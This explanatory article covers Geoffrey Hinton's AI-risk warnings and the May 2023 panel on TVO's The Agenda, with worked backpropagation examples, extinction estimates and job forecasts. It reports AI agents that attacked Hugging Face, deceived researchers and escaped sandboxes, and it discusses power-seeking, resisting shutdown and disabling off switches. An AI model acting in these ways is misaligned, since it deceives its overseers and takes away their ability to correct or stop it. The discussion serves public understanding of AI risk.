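# Geoffrey Hinton and AI risk on TVO's The Agenda with Steve Paikin

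## What did The Agenda broadcast about Hinton and his work?

The Agenda with Steve Paikin was the flagship current affairs programme of TVO, the public broadcaster of Ontario, Canada. It ran on weekday evenings from 25 September 2006 to 27 June 2025. Each hour-long episode covered one or two topics through long interviews and panel discussions. Its host, Steve Paikin, is a journalist from Hamilton, Ontario, who joined TVO in 1992 and has moderated several televised debates between Canada's federal party leaders.

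Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto. He works on neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units that learn by changing the strengths of the connections between them. Nearly all of today's prominent AI systems are neural networks. Hinton shared a Nobel Prize for this work with John Hopfield of Princeton University and was "flabbergasted" at the honour, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton wins Nobel Prize in Physics* (2024). Journalists often call him the godfather of AI. He told London's Daily Telegraph that the name made him feel "slightly embarrassed", according to a University of Toronto news item on the interview. In May 2023 he left Google to speak freely about the dangers of the technology he had helped create.

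A 2016 broadcast covered Hinton's research, but its link to The Agenda is uncertain. On 11 May 2023, the programme aired a panel discussion of AI and its risks. The panel discussed Hinton's warning, but he did not take part.

### The 2016 segment

The evidence for the earlier broadcast is a short notice on a University of Toronto media page, *The code that runs our lives* (2016), dated 4 March 2016. According to its two-sentence synopsis, Hinton is a professor of computer science, and Google has "snapped up" his work on deep learning and now uses it to power its search engine. The notice invites readers to watch but does not mention TVO or Paikin, and no TVO page, recording or transcript of the segment has been found. It is therefore unconfirmed that the segment aired on The Agenda, and no question or answer from it can be responsibly quoted. Even if TVO did air it, the host may not have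 been Paikin, because the journalist Nam Kiwanuka joined the programme that year and stood in when he was away.

The subject was topical. On 15 March 2016, eleven days after the date on the notice, Google's program AlphaGo completed a 4–1 win over Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional Go player. Because AlphaGo relied on deep learning, the Canadian news magazine Maclean's asked Hinton to explain it and discuss the past, present and future of AI in *The meaning of AlphaGo, the AI program that beat a Go champ* (2016). That June, he was the guest on the business podcast Metis Strategy for *Geoff Hinton, the Father of Deep Learning* (2016), which covered topics including his work at both the university and Google, the field's progress towards "true artificial intelligence", and why he had chosen to take a doctorate in AI when few people cared about the subject. These interviews can't replace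 the missing segment, but they give an idea of what interviewers wanted from him in 2016.

### How a neural network learns

A 2018 Toronto Life profile traced Hinton's idea to his teens, when a friend described how a hologram stores the record of an object throughout rather than in one place. Hinton thought the brain stored information the same way, across a network of cells, and wondered whether a computer could too. Most AI researchers thought it couldn't, and that computers learned best from rules and logic written by programmers. Hinton's doctoral supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, also preferred that approach.

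A neural network is made of units that roughly imitate nerve cells. According to University of Toronto Magazine, these units exchange signals with their neighbours by switching on or off. The network learns by adjusting the strengths of its connections, which engineers call weights. Its knowledge is stored in those weights, not in rules that someone wrote down.

The smallest case has one unit and one connection. The unit multiplies its input x by the weight w to give the output, y = w × x. Training supplies a target t, which is the output the unit should have given, and a formula for the error, E = ½(y − t)². If the input is 2 and the weight is 0.5, the output is 1. If the target is 2, the error is ½(1 − 2)² = 0.5.

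The gradient is used to decide which way to change the weight. It is the rate at which the error changes as the weight grows. For the formula above, it is (y − t) × x, or (1 − 2) × 2 = −2. A negative gradient means that a larger weight would make the error smaller, so the weight should go up. The programmer chooses a learning rate, a small number that scales the step. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7. The same input now gives an output of 1.4, and the error falls to ½(1.4 − 2)² = 0.18. Each further step repeats the calculation with the new weight.

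| Steps taken | Weight | Output (target 2) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 1.64 | 0.065 |
| 3 | 0.892 | 1.784 | 0.023 |

Each step closes 40 per cent of the remaining gap, so the weight approaches 1, the value at which an input of 2 gives an output of 2. With a learning rate of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the first step would raise the weight from 0.5 to 1.5 and the output from 1 to 3, the second would return both to their starting values, and the unit would never learn.

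Deep learning means training neural networks that have many layers of units, each layer feeding the next. This is harder than training a single unit because the data give a target only for the last layer. Nobody knows what a unit in the middle of the network should have output, so it is not obvious how to correct the connections that lead into it.

Backpropagation solves this by working out how each connection contributed to an error, so that all of them can change in the direction that reduces it. If a second unit is added after the first, with a weight of 1 on the connection between them, the first unit still outputs 1, the second passes it on unchanged, and the error is still 0.5. The gradient for the second connection is calculated as before, by multiplying the miss, −1, by the incoming signal, 1, which gives −1. For the first connection, the method carries the miss backwards by multiplying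 it by the second weight, 1, and then multiplies the result by the input, 2, which gives −2. With the same learning rate, the weights rise to 0.7 and 1.1. The output becomes 2 × 0.7 × 1.1 = 1.54, and the error drops to about 0.11.

In a larger network the sweep goes on in the same way, layer by layer, from the output to the input, and at each layer it reuses what it has already worked out for the layer above. One sweep yields the gradient for every connection. The obvious alternative is to nudge a single weight, run the network again and see whether the error has shrunk, which would take a separate run for each of millions of weights. (Real networks also bend the output of each unit with a simple non-linear function. Without it, a stack of layers would do no more than one layer can: the two weights in the example, 0.5 and 1, act exactly like a single weight of 0.5.)

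Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation in a 1986 paper, which showed that networks trained this way form useful internal representations of their data. The writer in University of Toronto Magazine went further and claimed that Hinton "pretty much invented the field" of deep learning. That is generous, since the Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying calculation in 1970, Paul Werbos proposed using it to train neural networks in 1974, and Hinton has credited the basic idea to Rumelhart. Hinton's contribution was as much persistence as invention, because he kept working on neural networks through the years when most of his colleagues had given up on them.

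### Toronto's AI boom

Hinton did most of that work in Toronto. He moved to the university in 1987 and has been affiliated with it ever since, apart from three years in London around the turn of the century. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds long-term research groups across universities, made him a fellow when he arrived. In 2004 it backed a new programme on neural computation, which he led for ten years. He later shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with two other members, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. LeCun, once a junior researcher in Hinton's group, became one of the firmest opponents of his warnings, and Paikin read one of LeCun's posts to the 2023 panel.

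In 2012, Hinton and two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet, a deep network that won an international image-recognition contest. The three formed a company, DNNresearch, which Google bought in March 2013 for $44 million. This is presumably the purchase described as "snapped up" in the 2016 synopsis. Hinton then divided his time between Google and his university research. Two more of his former students, Richard Zemel and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, joined the faculty and had offices along the same hallway.

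Success like this worried Canadians as much as it pleased them, because successful people could easily leave. The University of Toronto's *Machine learning and market intelligence* reports that the city's mayor, John Tory, complained of a national "tendency not to recognize our resident brainpower" at a Toronto event on machine learning where Hinton was among the speakers. Tory said that part of his job was to see that innovators did not have to leave town. The article also quotes Hinton as once telling Wired magazine that AI researchers "are no longer the lunatic fringe; we are the lunatic core."

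The Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto that Hinton co-founded in 2017, was an answer to this worry. He became its chief scientific adviser. Hinton, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, a set of slides in the files of the university's Governing Council, put the case for it in a few lines. The institute would "stop the brain drain", develop applications of the new AI with a special emphasis on healthcare, train the skilled people that Ontario's industry needed, and help local companies to start and to grow. The plan for the money was mostly a plan for people:

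- The institute would employ research scientists of its own, with courtesy appointments at universities.
- It would pay all or part of the salaries of additional professors, in whichever departments wanted them.
- It would support many more graduate students.
- It would top up pay to attract and keep the best researchers.

Beside the last item, Hinton noted that, according to the New York Times, companies were paying new deep learning PhDs between $300,000 and $500,000. A university could not match that on an ordinary salary scale. The rest of the budget included rent at MaRS, an innovation centre near the campus.

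The Agenda covered the boom, though the surviving listings do not connect that coverage with Hinton. TVEpGuides' *The Agenda with Steve Paikin*, an online episode guide, has summaries for the season that began in September 2017, the first after the Vector Institute opened. On 24 October the programme asked whether the corridor between Toronto and Waterloo could become one of the world's great technology clusters. On 13 November it discussed "how to ensure that artificial intelligence is developed responsibly", and on 6 December it discussed automation and jobs. In March 2018 it covered art and comedy made with machines, and later that month driverless cars, after an Uber vehicle had killed a pedestrian. The summaries from September to mid-April mention neither Hinton nor the institute. However, the entries for the three autumn programmes give each topic only one sentence and name no guests,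 so someone may well have discussed either on air.

The Agenda had already hosted Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has argued for many years that AI more capable than people could destroy humanity. He was on a panel about robotics and the future of evolution, which is listed under *Talks by Steve Paikin* in PIRSA, the video archive of the Perimeter Institute, a physics centre in Waterloo.

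### Hinton leaves Google, and the panel of May 2023

In 2023, unlike before, such a warning came from the man who had helped to build the technology. The rapid progress of large language models prompted it. These are neural networks that engineers train on a great deal of text to predict the next word. The company OpenAI had released the best known of them, ChatGPT, in late 2022. Training works as in the worked example above, but on an enormous scale. The network predicts, the error measures how far off the prediction was, and backpropagation adjusts the weights.

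Hinton announced his resignation from Google at the beginning of May. He wanted to talk openly about the risks of AI, and said that part of him now regretted his life's work. Soon afterwards, his own university, the University of Toronto, interviewed him at his home in London for *The Godfather in Conversation*. "Nobody really knows what's going to happen," he said. "I'm just sounding the alarm." He also explained why the digital intelligence behind ChatGPT might have an unexpected advantage over human intelligence, and how people could lose control of a technology that could also lead to new treatments for disease.

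Paikin opened the 11 May 2023 episode of The Agenda by asking "Do we need to pump the brakes on AI?", according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Risk and uncertainty* (2023). He then told his guests about the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month halt to training the most powerful AI systems, and about Hinton's departure from Google. Paikin quoted Hinton's advice to compare current AI with the AI of five years earlier and imagine another change of the same size, which Hinton called "scary".

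He had three guests:

- Gillian Hadfield was a professor of law and of strategic management at the University of Toronto and the director of its Schwartz Reisman Institute, which studies technology and society. She had signed the pause letter.
- Pedro Domingos was a professor emeritus of computer science at the University of Washington and the author of The Master Algorithm, a popular book on machine learning.
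- Jérémie Harris was a co-founder of Gladstone AI and the author of a popular book on quantum physics.

Two of the three knew Hinton personally. Domingos told Paikin that he had known him for a long time, and Hinton sat on the advisory board of Hadfield's institute. Hadfield had talked with him at length about his change of mind, which she attributed to real surprise at the progress of the previous six months. She thought many people had not expected that simply making language models larger would produce such abilities. Hadfield was also a senior policy adviser at OpenAI, which viewers might have wanted to know. She did mention on air that she worked with people there.

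The fullest printed record of the discussion is a condensed transcript from the Rotman School of Management (2023), the University of Toronto's business school. Paikin speaks fifteen times in it and names Hinton in three of those turns: when he introduces the discussion, when he asks Hadfield for her reaction to Hinton's comments, and when he asks Domingos whether such a warning gives him pause. The rest of the hour's debate was about AI in general, and covered extinction, malicious use and regulation.

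Rotman's editors shortened and tidied the panel conversation and left out the opening question about the brakes. The institute's article reports some of the same remarks in slightly different words. In one version Hadfield signed the pause letter "so that we'd be having this conversation"; in the other, "so that we would have these very conversations". The meaning is the same, but small differences in wording are not reliable evidence. Both accounts also come from places where Hadfield worked. The institute's article quotes her at length, Harris once and Domingos not at all, so Rotman's transcript is a much better guide to the disagreement. The transcript directs readers to TVO's website for the full video.

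Paikin is not known to have interviewed Hinton after May 2023. The Agenda went off the air two years later, and no one has shown that it ever asked Hinton himself its questions about extinction, jobs and regulation. He answered those questions for other interviewers.

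## Could AI end human life or human control?

Hinton explained his alarm in interviews and lectures throughout 2023. He argued that digital intelligence can learn in a way that brains cannot, so it may become much more capable than people. Such a system may take control because control would help it achieve whatever goal people have given it. People could go extinct, or they could survive in a world they no longer run.

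### Copies that share what they learn

For about 50 years, Hinton assumed that the way to improve AI was to make it more like a brain. In PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), an interview that aired two days before the panel, he gave three reasons for changing his mind. Google's chatbot PaLM could explain why his jokes were funny, which he used as a test of understanding. ChatGPT had thousands of times more knowledge than any person, with only about a trillion connections by his estimate, compared with 100 trillion in a brain. He had also recently become convinced that digital systems had the better learning method, because they can share what they learn.

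A company can run one model on 10,000 machines and give each copy different data. Every copy has the same connections, so a change that one learns will work in all the others. Suppose a unit like the one in the worked example above has two inputs, each with a weight of 0.5. One copy trains on a case in which the first input is 2, the second is 0 and the target is 2, and its first weight rises to 0.7. Another copy trains on the same case with the inputs swapped, and its second weight rises to 0.7. If the copies then add their changes together, both weights become 0.7 in each copy, and each copy gives a better answer to the case that only the other copy trained on.

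People can't copy knowledge directly from one brain to another, because no two brains have the same wiring, so they have to put what they know into sentences. Hinton told PBS that sentences carry hundreds of bits a second and that copies of a model can exchange trillions, roughly ten billion times as many.

He reached this view while working on the problem of AI's huge electricity consumption. A brain runs on about 12 watts, according to Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*, a profile from late 2023. Hinton tried to design a system that learned more like a brain. It used less power, but it was less capable and passed on knowledge as slowly as a human teacher. "I suddenly decided I was wrong," he said.

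Comparing how much models and people know with how many connections they have is the weaker part of this argument. Language models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so we should expect them to know more facts. A person still needs far fewer examples to learn most things, and knowing a lot is different from planning or judging well. These objections don't weaken the point about copying, since people have no comparable ability.

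### From a goal to control

Hinton told Toronto Life that people will give AI systems goals and let them work out the steps, just as a general tells soldiers to defeat the other side without telling them when to pull the trigger. This was his answer to people who might expect engineers to build AI with no wish to take control. In *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), from the podcast One Decision, he gave the example of an AI with the goal of getting from Britain to North America, which will derive the "subgoal" of getting to an airport. He expects capable systems to seek more control because it helps with almost any goal.

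Hinton thinks that if people tried to switch off a superintelligence, it would talk the person at the switch out of it, as an adult could outwit two-year-olds who were in charge. He told One Decision that it might also be able to disable the switch, because by then AI would be allocating the work in data centres.

### What his numbers measure

Hinton has put several figures on these dangers, and they do not all answer the same question:

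- In March 2023, CBS News asked for the chance of AI "just wiping out humanity". He laughed, said it was between 0 and 100 per cent, and would add only that it was "not inconceivable", according to the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*. He did give a date for general-purpose AI. Futurism's *It's not inconceivable* reports that he now expected it in 20 years or less, where he had once thought 20 to 50.
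- In June 2024, he told BNN Bloomberg (2024) that there was a 50-50 chance of AI becoming more intelligent than people within 20 years.
- In December 2024, he told BBC radio that the chance of human extinction within 30 years was 10 to 20 per cent. His earlier figure was 10 per cent, according to NDTV.
- In April 2025, he spoke to CBS about the possibility that AIs will become much smarter than people and "just take control away from us", as Fortune quoted him. He put that at 10 to 20 per cent and called it a wild guess. He also expected superintelligence in 4 to 19 years, according to PPC Land.
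- In October 2026, he gave the Guardian a figure of 10 to 20 per cent for extinction in the coming decades, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. About a week later came Alpañés (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, an El País article whose headline quotes him as saying "I think there's a 1% chance it will destroy us".

The two figures from 2024 are consistent. If AI has an even chance of overtaking people, and can cause extinction only if it does, then a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction implies a 20 to 40 per cent chance once AI is ahead. The implied chance would be somewhat lower in practice, because the extinction estimate covers ten more years in which AI could overtake people. The two figures from October 2026 are inconsistent, because both concern the destruction of humanity and one is at least ten times the other.

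Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, had complained the month before that Hinton's number was not based on science or research. Hinton replied that he was trying to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, not making a prediction. He pointed out that nobody would get into a car with a 10 per cent chance of overturning. That is a good defence of the warning, but Hinton largely concedes Huang's point about the number, so a change in Hinton's figure is weak evidence that the danger has changed.

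### Harris and the case from power-seeking

On The Agenda, Paikin asked Jérémie Harris whether AI posed an existential risk. Harris said the argument was "backed by a lot more evidence than most people realize", and named power-seeking as one of Hinton's concerns. Later Paikin asked why Harris assumed that a more intelligent system would want to conquer people. Harris called it an inference, not an assumption. He said systems look for positions that keep many options open because options are useful for whatever objective they have.

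Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simple case, an agent stands at a fork where the left path leads to one final outcome and the right path leads to a junction with three. If the agent's goal is equally likely to favour any of the four outcomes, the right path is the better choice three times out of four. This is because more outcomes lie beyond the junction, even though the agent has no liking for the junction or for power. Being switched off resembles the left path, since it leaves the agent with a single outcome, so for most goals the best plan avoids it.

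The theorem applies to perfect planners and counts across all possible goals. A trained network is not a perfect planner, and engineers do not choose goals at random. Turner himself later cautioned against treating the result as a forecast about real systems.

The experimental evidence was also thin when Harris spoke. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had found that larger language models more often gave answers in favour of gaining resources and preserving their goals, but these were answers to written questions. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and found it ineffective at gathering resources and copying itself without help. Harris told Paikin that researchers had "very robustly addressed" the objections to power-seeking, "at least in my opinion", but that claim was too strong for the evidence available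 in May 2023.

Harris also cited a poll in which 48 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. He compared it to boarding a plane when half its engineers gave it a 10 per cent chance of crashing. The figure matches the 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, by the research group AI Impacts. The group contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2021, and 738 (17 per cent) responded. It asked them to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then to divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Forty-eight per cent gave the worst outcome at least a 10 per cent chance. The median estimate was 5 per cent, and a quarter of respondents put the chance at zero.

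Harris gave the right number but left out the assumption behind it and the survey's response rate. The response rate matters because researchers who worry about AI may have been more willing to reply. His plane comparison is also poor, because aircraft engineers can learn from records of real crashes and no such records exist for superintelligent systems.

The survey's organizers repeated it in the autumn of 2023, and 2,778 researchers responded, about 15 per cent of those contacted. Between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording of the question. Pedro Domingos told Paikin that most AI researchers "do not think AI poses an existential threat". That is fair if he meant that most consider such an outcome unlikely, but wrong if he meant that most rule it out.

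### "AIs don't want anything"

Paikin asked Domingos whether Hinton's alarm gave him pause, and Domingos said it did not. He called Hinton a great researcher but also an anarchist and "a bit other-worldly", and warned against reading too much into his remarks. In this reply, Domingos commented on Hinton's character and did not address his argument.

Domingos's main objection was that people choose the functions AI optimizes. He quoted Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, who he said had replied to Hinton that "AIs don't want anything". Domingos later compared the objective function, the formula that scores a system's performance, to a car's steering wheel. He also argued that AI is for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. A sudoku, for example, may take an hour to solve but a minute to check.

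He was right that people choose the function. In the worked example above, a programmer chose the error formula, and everything the unit learned served to reduce that error. But nobody chose the weights, and in a large network nobody can foresee every method that the training will favour. Many important goals are also hard to check. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) reported for Fortune an example that Hinton gave in September 2026. A moderately intelligent AI told to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere might conclude that the best method was to get rid of people. A really smart one would realize that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they would have a better world to live in. Domingos would probably have welcomed the second part of this example, since he told Paikin that "stupid AI is unsafe AI". However, an AI can understand what people meant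 without having it as a goal.

Paikin also read out a post in which LeCun said that engineers could make AI "both super-intelligent and submissive to humans", and that intelligent beings, including humans, do not necessarily want to dominate. LeCun argued this at greater length to The Hub, a Canadian news outlet, in June 2023. He said that the desire to dominate evolved in social species such as baboons and chimpanzees, that orangutans lack it, and that engineers need not build it into machines. He expected people to develop more intelligent systems gradually, to be able to turn them off, and to make them safe as they had made jet engines safe.

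This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence brings ambition, but a weaker one to Hinton and Harris, whose argument needs only for control to be useful to a system in reaching its other goals. LeCun's confidence also rested on his own design, which nobody had yet built. He told The Hub that models like ChatGPT were "intrinsically unsafe", and bet that more controllable systems would replace them within five years. He did not believe that making ChatGPT-like models larger would produce human-level intelligence. If he was wrong about that, his own view that they are unsafe supports Hinton.

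Events in 2026 offered a partial test of the disagreement. In July, hundreds of AI agents (systems that act on a task with little supervision) carried out a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Ma's summary of Hinton's account, people had told the agents to work out how to exploit a software flaw. The agents learned to collaborate and deceived human researchers to hide what they had done. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed further hacks, some of which happened after it had added safeguards in response to the July attack.

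Domingos could fairly say that these agents were pursuing a task people had set, and nothing in Hinton's account suggests that they sought power for its own sake. But they deceived the researchers without being asked to, and they got out of the sandboxes, the enclosed environments that engineers had built to hold them. Their escape counts against Domingos's claim to Paikin that AI is "not something that we can't control", whether or not they wanted anything.

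### How far off was human-level AI?

Domingos expected human-level AI eventually, but he told Paikin it was still very far away. He gave no date, so nobody can prove him wrong, but his judgment looks worse now than it did then. In the 2022 survey, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2060. A year later, the combined forecast had moved that date to 2047.

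By October 2026, Hinton was using GPT for his own research. He discussed a 30-year-old idea for an algorithm with the model, which designed the experiments, ran the code and reported the results within minutes. The same cycle used to take about a week, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of his interview on the podcast Smart Girl Dumb Questions. Hinton still had to choose the problem and decide what the results meant, which leaves a gap between GPT and a scientist, but a much narrower one than Domingos described. In September 2026, Anthropic said its Claude AI had helped discover an enzyme system with properties similar to the gene-editing tool CRISPR's, as Ma notes.

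### Hadfield's two corrections

Gillian Hadfield thought people were misreading Hinton. In the Rotman School of Management transcript, she says he meant that the behaviour of these systems was so uncertain that people should study the problem and not get ahead of it, and that he was not claiming to know there was an existential risk. Her reading was accurate at the time. Hinton had just told PBS that it would be foolish to be either optimistic or pessimistic, though he thought it possible that humanity was "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence".

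In a lecture on 27 October 2023 that Hadfield's institute co-hosted, Hinton said, "My guess is that they will take over," according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*. He called this his best guess and hoped he was wrong. A person can be very uncertain and still think one outcome the most likely, so the lecture does not contradict Hadfield's summary, but her summary no longer covered everything he believed. The lecture is harder to reconcile with his April 2025 estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI taking control, because most people would not call an outcome with those odds their best guess.

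In her other correction, Hadfield said she worried about autonomous agents that were already trading on financial markets and reviewing job candidates. She did not expect a rogue AI to set out to kill everyone, "Terminator-style", but asked how people could stop these agents from wreaking havoc on complex systems. A small example occurred on 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Automated trading programs made the fall worse, though they were not intelligent and had no intention of harming anyone.

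Hadfield presented this as an alternative to the rogue AI story, but it may lead to the same outcome. David Duvenaud, who works on AI safety at the University of Toronto, told Toronto Life that companies and countries would hand more and more decisions to machines for fear of falling behind their competitors. People would "gradually get squeezed out" of the parts of civilization that matter. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the same argument to The Hub, using AI chief executives and AI generals as examples. This could happen without any system going rogue, and an off switch would be little help, because whoever used it would lose to a rival who did not. Duvenaud added that this would guarantee a loss of influence, but not extinction.

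### The hope for AI that cares about people

Hinton has come to think that less time remains to make AI safe. In September 2026 he told reporters in Washington that Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures, and in October he spoke of one or two years to prepare. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that in November he and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that time was running out. TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off* quotes him as saying that month that it might turn out to be true that "we would have been better off never developing it."

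In The Spectator's *‘We may be history’* (2023), Hinton compared AI to aliens who had landed without anyone quite noticing, because they spoke such good English. He was still talking about "alien beings" in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), an article for Britain's Channel 4 News.

Hinton has become more definite about the remedy. In 2023 he told the University of Toronto that people might be able to keep AI "caring much more about people than they care about themselves", and added, "But maybe not." By July 2025 he was calling benevolent AI the only hope. He compared humanity to the owner of a cute tiger cub that will certainly be able to kill its owner when it grows up. A superintelligence will be able to wipe people out, he told One Decision, so "it mustn't want to". He said nobody knew how to ensure this. Engineers write the code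 for how a network learns, but not for what it learns, so he thought their control was more like a parent's than a programmer's. Current chatbots learn from everything on the web, "including the diaries of serial killers", and he thought good examples would help.

In August 2025 Hinton began to talk about giving AI "maternal instincts". He said a mother and baby were the only example he knew of a more intelligent being under the control of a less intelligent one. LeCun responded that this was a simplified version of what he had proposed for years, which was to build obedience and empathy into AI's design. They still disagreed about the danger but nearly agreed on how to address it. When Hinton repeated the idea in New York in the spring of 2026, cognitive scientists objected, and TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) describes a dispute over whether AI is a new kind of being or only a prediction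 tool, which would have no instincts to shape.

In the September 2026 interview that Ma reports, Hinton said that even a very benevolent superintelligence might not leave people in charge. It would push people aside only when its task required it, but if it were much smarter than people, "a lot of the time it just will take control away from us", because that would be the way to get things done.

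## What did they expect for jobs and misinformation?

The May 2023 panel said little about jobs, although The Agenda had discussed them that January with Gillian Hadfield, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, according to the University of Toronto Faculty of Law's *ChatGPT is a "game changer" for artificial intelligence* (2023). A chapter list posted by The Agenda, apparently for the January programme, has six minutes on whether ChatGPT will take people's jobs and seven and a half on misinformation. In May, Hadfield gave the only concrete example about work, saying she had seen tools like ChatGPT do in a few minutes what would usually take a lawyer a week.

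### Is AI like the steam engine?

Hadfield was answering Paikin's question about why AI was any different from earlier technologies. Paikin said that nobody knew what the printing press, the internet, the cotton gin or the steam engine would do until people had used them for a while.

Jérémie Harris replied that human intellectual capacity had been "the one constant" through all those changes, so the past would be no guide if AI exceeded it. Hadfield thought the difference was speed, because a general-purpose technology can transform whole markets at once. Pedro Domingos thought AI was much like earlier technologies. Nobody had foreseen their best uses either, he said, and people had worked to spread the good applications and contain the bad ones. He expected people's ability to use AI, not the technology itself, to set the pace.

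In other interviews, Hinton gave an answer close to Harris's, but about work. He told Global News in *Why the ‘godfather of AI’ says Industrial Revolution-style job changes loom* (2024) that he expects disruption on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Machines then made human strength "more or less irrelevant", and he thinks AI will do the same to human intelligence, according to eWeek's *A Stark Warning*. People who had lived by physical labour moved into jobs that needed thought, but Hinton doubts that workers will have similar work to move into this time. If AI can do all routine mental work, he asked in an interview reported by Fortune (2025), "then what new jobs is it going to create?" Legal Cheek (2025) noted that he thinks paralegals are among the workers in trouble, which fits Hadfield's example.

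Hinton's argument is weakest where it assumes that AI will do all mental tasks. The economist Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and he was wrong. Hinton can point to far better machines than Simon could. But as long as AI does only some mental tasks, people can move to the others, and the effect on jobs depends on how many people those tasks can employ.

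### Which jobs, and who gains

Hinton sorts jobs by the demand for the work. In PBS's *Canada Files* (2025), he described his niece's job answering letters of complaint for a health service. Each letter used to take her 25 minutes. Now she scans the complaint, has a chatbot write the reply, then checks it and adjusts the tone, all in about five minutes. She is five times as productive, but the health service doesn't need five times as many replies.

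If each worker produces p times as much and customers want d times as much, the number of workers needed is multiplied by d/p. For the letters, p is 5 and d is about 1, so five people can do the work of 25. Hinton thinks healthcare is different because people would happily take 10 or 100 times as much of it. Economists call such demand elastic. With p at 5 and d at 10, the service would need twice as many staff. But d depends on budgets as well as on how much healthcare patients want.

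Hinton does not think job losses have to be bad. "In a decent society, that would be great," he told PBS two days before the panel, since everyone could share in the higher output. But he expects the gains to go to the employers who cut jobs, not to the workers who lose them, and he thinks a wider gap between the two will make it easier for populists to win over voters. He blames this on how people organize society, not on AI.

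### The radiologists

Hinton made his best-known forecast about work at a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* quotes it in full. He compared radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but not yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, because it would get far more experience. He added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that the other speakers on stage did not challenge him.

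Gans separates the prediction in this statement from the advice, which was bad. An American doctor who began training in radiology in 2016 would have finished in about 2021, during a shortage of radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 per cent in ten years. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year, and in May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 posts, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the number of radiologists at the Mayo Clinic rose by 55 per cent between 2016 and 2025, to 400.

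Pay and vacancies are better evidence of demand for radiologists than headcount. Training places limit the number of radiologists, so the profession could have kept growing even while demand weakened. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area is about 600 people short, but this popular figure doesn't belong in the argument because it refers to the technologists who perform scans, not the doctors who read them.

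The prediction about the technology was much closer to being right. The American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products that US regulators have cleared, and a large Swedish trial tested such a product in breast screening. Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. Kristina Lång and colleagues, who published their first results in 2023, used AI to pick out the low-risk images that needed only one reader, so a doctor still looked at every image. Among some 80,000 women, this cut the number of readings by 44 per cent, and the radiologists found at least as many cancers.

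Hinton's account of his mistake has changed. In May 2023 he told PBS only that progress on reading scans had been slightly slower than he expected. Two years later, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He was too kind to himself, because his advice to stop training radiologists makes sense only if image analysis is nearly the whole job.

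He was franker in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), where he called it "a bad prediction" and gave two reasons. The first was that demand is elastic, so cheaper readings lead to more scans. The second was that he had not known what radiologists do. He had based his idea of the job on a former student with a medical degree who did not much like people and had taken a job only interpreting scans. Most radiologists also advise other doctors and talk to patients, and some carry out procedures. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually.

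A machine's skill at a task is therefore not enough to forecast what will happen to jobs. The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, whose book *Messy Jobs* is quoted in Chicago Booth Review, describe most jobs as bundles of tasks that one person has to perform together, so a forecaster also needs to know whether the employer can split the bundle. Law and money matter too. The US public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final read, and it is unclear who would be held responsible for a tumour that an AI missed. Forecasts also depend on demand, which in radiology has grown faster than productivity.

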